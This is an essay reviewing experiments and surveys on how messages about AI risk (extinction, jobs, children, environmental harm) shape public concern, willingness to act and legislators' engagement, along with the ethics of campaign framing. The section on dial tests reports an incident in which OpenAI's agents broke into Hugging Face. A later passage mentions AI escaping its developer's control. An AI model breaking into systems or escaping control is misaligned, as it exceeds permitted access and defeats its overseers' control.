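Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments in 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The 10,800 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

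Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short summaries about AI's existential risks, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

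The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings, compared with reading nothing. A dash means the study did not use that rating.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
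| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the two effects on existential harm and the +0.18 in Study 1 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. The only sign of distraction is the −0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. The published figures for Study 3 imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the same rating, so a small distraction effect is still possible but a large one is unlikely. In Study 3, people in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

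The result suits Gilardi's view, expressed in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that public debate should not be "either-or". But he and Hoes registered their hypotheses in advance, which left them less room to pick convenient results.

The experiments measured people's concern minutes after they had read a few headlines. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about a petition and AI policy, but their article concentrates on the ratings of concern. Many critics of the superintelligence account worry more about institutions than about individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the finding counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A legislative committee that spends the spring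 on superintelligence has less time for biased hiring software, even if every member remains equally worried about both.

### Which messages make people want to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know what would mobilise people. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time over 15 rounds and asked them each time which they found most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

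Jobs was the highest-scoring theme, children also scored well, and existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks the themes against each other, so one of them always comes last. Existential risk could have ranked last even if all 18 messages had made people eager to act, and jobs could have ranked first even if none had. There was no control group that saw no message, and nobody had to sign anything. Each theme also had only three messages, so one poor sentence could change a theme's score a lot. A line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real lowered the score for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero.

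Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. They base these explanations on research into other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these apply to AI. Their focus groups also complicate the result for jobs, since participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw the threat to those jobs as political, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

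Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on an online forum, reports that participants read about different harms from AI and that the researchers then measured their willingness to act. Environmental damage scored 100 on an index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative, so the 14 probably does not mean that 14 percent of readers would act.

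Extinction came last in both studies, which makes the finding more credible than one study alone would. The results for jobs agree less. One reason may be that Trippenbach and colleagues did not test environmental harm, which came first in Britain, so jobs were not compared with it.

By the end of the British trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence of action than a stated intention, but the total does not show which harm produced the most signatures.

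The issues that concern people most seem to differ from those they are most willing to act on. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern in Social Change Lab's research, and infers that it is also the most likely cause of protest. That inference is doubtful if the forum post is right that environmental damage topped the index.

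The forum post also compares real campaigns. About 300 people attended the largest protest yet by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, while a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is not entirely fair, since signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a march. The townspeople, who succeeded in stopping the data centre, also had a single local project to oppose.

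#### Who wanted to know

Both studies come from people who want to build public pressure for AI regulation. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work for the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They argue that governments will not adequately reduce AI risk, including the risk of extinction, unless the public demands it.

Social Change Lab said in a Manifund funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that it aimed to produce evidence that AI safety campaigners and their funders could use immediately. Its recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund and the Joseph Rowntree Foundation. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), it had already offered its research to help a future AI safety movement.

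Such aims do not invalidate a result, and both groups reached a conclusion that many people who fear extinction would not welcome. But researchers' attitudes can affect what they find. The University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people’s experiences and opinions* reports that researchers who are positive about AI tend to find that the public is too, while critics tend to find that the public is worried.

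### When the warning has already come true

These tests took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The research firm Engagious was in the middle of its own dial tests when details of the break-in emerged. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to record their moment-to-moment reactions as they listen to a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in late July and in August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

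The first script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face breach, which most participants had not heard of. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that talk of future dangers no longer struck people as fearmongering.

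The report gives no scores and no number of participants. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users of AI did not believe about themselves, and argued instead that AI is dehumanising. It also admitted that the dangers sounded like science fiction. As a result, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the incident. Engagious wanted a story that would win support for safety rules, and called the rival, optimistic script it tested the "opposition".

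Still, the result raises doubts about the explanation that people shut out frightening messages. If these participants had been avoiding thoughts of death, a vivid example should have made them more resistant. Their first reaction may have been ordinary scepticism about a danger they had seen no evidence for.

In Engagious's first round, participants supported all six measures it proposed, including incident reports and a way to turn off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives responded better to specific measures than to "more regulation". Campaigners may therefore not need to persuade people that superintelligence is dangerous to gain their support for a kill switch.

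### Support for rules

An experiment on AI's environmental effects shows that people's beliefs can change substantially without a corresponding change in their policy views. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read nothing or one of four short texts. Two texts described how AI could save energy, and two described its electricity use and emissions. Within each pair, one text cited a scientist and the other a journalist.

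Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. Those who read no text gave AI's environmental impact an average rating of 8.5, slightly positive. The negative texts lowered this rating by 29.4 points, and the positive ones raised it by 20.5. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies averaged 41.7 among participants who read no text. The negative texts raised that support by 5.4 points, less than a fifth of their effect on the impact rating.

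Even the 5.4-point effect is a little uncertain. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted its direction in advance, so they tested only for a change in that direction. The result would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance in a test that allowed for a change in either direction.

The negative texts also lowered people's stated intention to use AI by 9.3 points, but had no significant effect on whether they preferred an AI-enabled thermostat to a traditional one. Citing a scientist rather than a journalist made almost no difference. A Canadian public research council supported the work, and the economists who ran the study were not designing a campaign.

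Polls show broad support for AI rules, but the size of the majority depends on the question. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey by a think tank that advocates such rules. In most of the policy questions, people chose between a proposal and the strongest objection to it, which is a fairer test than asking about the proposal alone. Support for oversight ranged from 59 percent, for national-security testing of the most capable models, to 78 percent. The proposals differed as well as the wording, so wording alone does not explain the 19-point gap. Voters preferred required safeguards to either a ban or no regulation.

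In the same survey, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters whether they agreed with three statements about human control, without presenting any objections. It found that 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. This figure is not comparable with the 59 percent, because people tend to agree with a statement when nobody mentions its drawbacks. The parties hardly differed, with 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans agreeing. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, likewise observe that AI has not yet become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies.

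The forum post cites a Gallup poll from October 2025 in which 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The question does mention a trade-off, but it combines AI safety with data security, so some of the 80 percent may have been thinking about protecting their personal data.

This kind of support puts little pressure on legislators if voters care more about other things. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in a list of the world's problems.

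Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* describes a dial test of five policy messages. The strongest messages named who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what to do about it. These elements resemble the four functions of frames that Entman described, although he did not claim that a text with all four would persuade more people.

Diffusion also found that only one of the frames it tested appealed to both Green voters and supporters of the right-wing party Reform, namely that regulation would rein in the power of technology billionaires. The finding appears in a discussion of how the Labour Party could hold its voters together. It shows that the description is politically useful, but not that billionaires' power is the main danger.

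### What legislators clicked on

Legislators may not respond as the public does, and only one of these experiments tested them. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators (*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with fact sheets, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The emails also differed in emphasis, as some stressed economic and geopolitical competition and others stressed ethical and social effects.

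*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control emails and stories raised it by 34 percent, a difference too small to favour either. Emphasising ethics worked as well as emphasising economics.

"Engagement" meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. The percentages are relative. If 30 in every 1,000 offices would have responded to the control email (an invented figure), a 34 percent increase would bring the number to about 40. A click shows that someone in the office was curious, but that person may have been an aide, and may have disagreed with the message. The experiment did not measure concern about AI, support for a bill or votes.

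Schiff and Schiff, who run an AI governance research lab at Purdue University, advise advocates not to underestimate stories. Their advice is reasonable for anyone trying to get a meeting, but it may be less useful once legislators have taken sides. When they sent the emails, ChatGPT did not exist and AI policy looked bipartisan. In *How new issues become polarized*, Schiff has since surveyed 129 state legislators and studied debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to find out how partisanship develops around a new issue like AI.

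ControlAI has had some success with extinction risk, the theme that the public ranked last. According to the forum post, ControlAI's team of three used it to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. There was no comparison group, so another argument might have persuaded more. But a long conversation with a politician leaves time to explain a danger that sounds implausible in one sentence.

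### The wording nobody has tested

None of these experiments compared liability, systemic risk or public goods with other ways of describing AI risk. Claims about what people infer from these terms therefore rest on argument and on how officials have used them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the language of liability to argue against new regulation, and the European Commission used the duties attached to systemic risk to question OpenAI and Anthropic. These cases show that officials find the terms useful, but not that the terms changed anyone's mind, since officials often use a word because it is in the law that gives them their powers.

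In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, the texts about electricity and emissions come closest to testing the description of AI risk as an externality, because pollution is the standard example of an externality. But those texts were about whether AI harms the environment, not about making companies pay for harm to others.

*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), from the FrameWorks Institute, comes closest to testing how describing AI risk in terms of liability affects the public. The institute, a non-profit that advises campaigners on language, surveyed 7,867 American adults in three waves between July 2022 and March 2023. Each participant read one of 32 messages or none. Some messages called for holding corporations responsible for the harm their AI does, and others appealed to the public interest or to collective responsibility. Most of the messages were about bias.

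In the later waves, FrameWorks asked whether citizens should be able to sue companies whose AI products cause harm. It combined the answers with those on other policies into a single score, so the effect on support for lawsuits is unknown. The results it published to support its advice concern what people understand. For instance, comparing AI to an echo of society's biases and adding that it reflects the interests of the powerful led to a 6.5 percent increase in agreement that biased generative AI causes harm.

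Some of these effects may be due to chance. Testing 32 messages on five groups of questions makes 160 comparisons, and about eight would pass the usual threshold for significance even if no message had any effect. The FrameWorks Institute also has its own goal of moving discussion away from corporate interests and inevitable harm and towards AI that reduces bias and serves "the greater public good", a phrase it uses in the everyday sense rather than the economic one.

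Surveys of the words people already use cannot show whether those words affect attitudes, because that requires randomly assigning people to different descriptions. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 12,000 Americans' metaphors for AI between May 2023 and August 2024. The metaphors, and the attitudes they implied, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, but they may have chosen the word because they already distrusted AI.

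A good experiment would describe the same incident to several groups, using a different vocabulary for each, then measure concern, support and action separately. It would be difficult to design because changing the vocabulary usually changes the claims as well. Calling an incident negligent accuses somebody of carelessness, while describing it as a systemic risk adds the claim that the failure could spread. If readers reacted differently, the cause might be the added claim rather than the vocabulary.

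### Choosing words for their effect

The evidence gives people who fear extinction a reason to talk about other harms instead. The technology entrepreneur who wrote the forum post takes the risk of catastrophe seriously but thinks campaigners who want the public to act must "meet them where they are" by talking about harms that are close and specific. The post argues that such campaigns can lead to much broader rules. After the British teenager Molly Russell died, a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. The Online Safety Act that followed gave platforms duties that went far beyond the content she had seen.

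Trippenbach and colleagues hope for a similar "spillover", in which anger about chatbots and suicide leads to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and whistleblower protections, all of which would also help against larger dangers. They compare this with how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. They admit that a campaign might instead end with parental controls or content warnings, which would do nothing about a system that escapes its developer's control. The forum post likewise calls the step from narrow harms to broad rules unproven.

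One objection is that speakers who take this approach misstate why they care. In a footnote, Trippenbach and colleagues describe themselves and other members of the AI safety community as people moved to act by warnings of mortal danger. A campaign that followed their advice would talk about jobs and children because those subjects test well, while its organisers mainly feared something else. Its leaflets could mislead readers about the organisers' motives even if every sentence in them were true.

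Suppose a mother joins such a campaign to protect her son from companion chatbots, and the government offers a choice between strict age checks and independent audits of the most advanced models. She would choose the age checks, but the organisers might prefer the audits. If she learned that they had picked child safety as a theme because it scored well, she could reasonably feel used, and might distrust the next warning about AI from anyone. She could find out because the advice is in a published paper, which the campaign's opponents can also read.

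The objection does not apply to everyone who talks about near-term harms. Many people worry about both chatbots and extinction, and they may start with whichever their audience understands. It is also fine to use a persuasive description if it is accurate. An engineer who expects AI disasters to resemble industrial ones can honestly speak of "accident risk". The phrase would be misleading if the speaker expected a machine to attack people on purpose and said "accident" only because it sounds more reasonable.

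Campaigners can also lead with nearby harms without hiding the others. Engagious tested a script that began with jobs, children and privacy, went on to a real incident, and then openly raised the possibility that AI might threaten humans by itself. Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about extinction did not consistently make people less concerned about present harms, which suggests that mentioning it may have little downside. It might still make people less willing to sign a petition. Nobody knows how much trust campaigners would lose by hiding what they fear most, because the researchers in these experiments never told participants afterwards what the people behind a message feared most.
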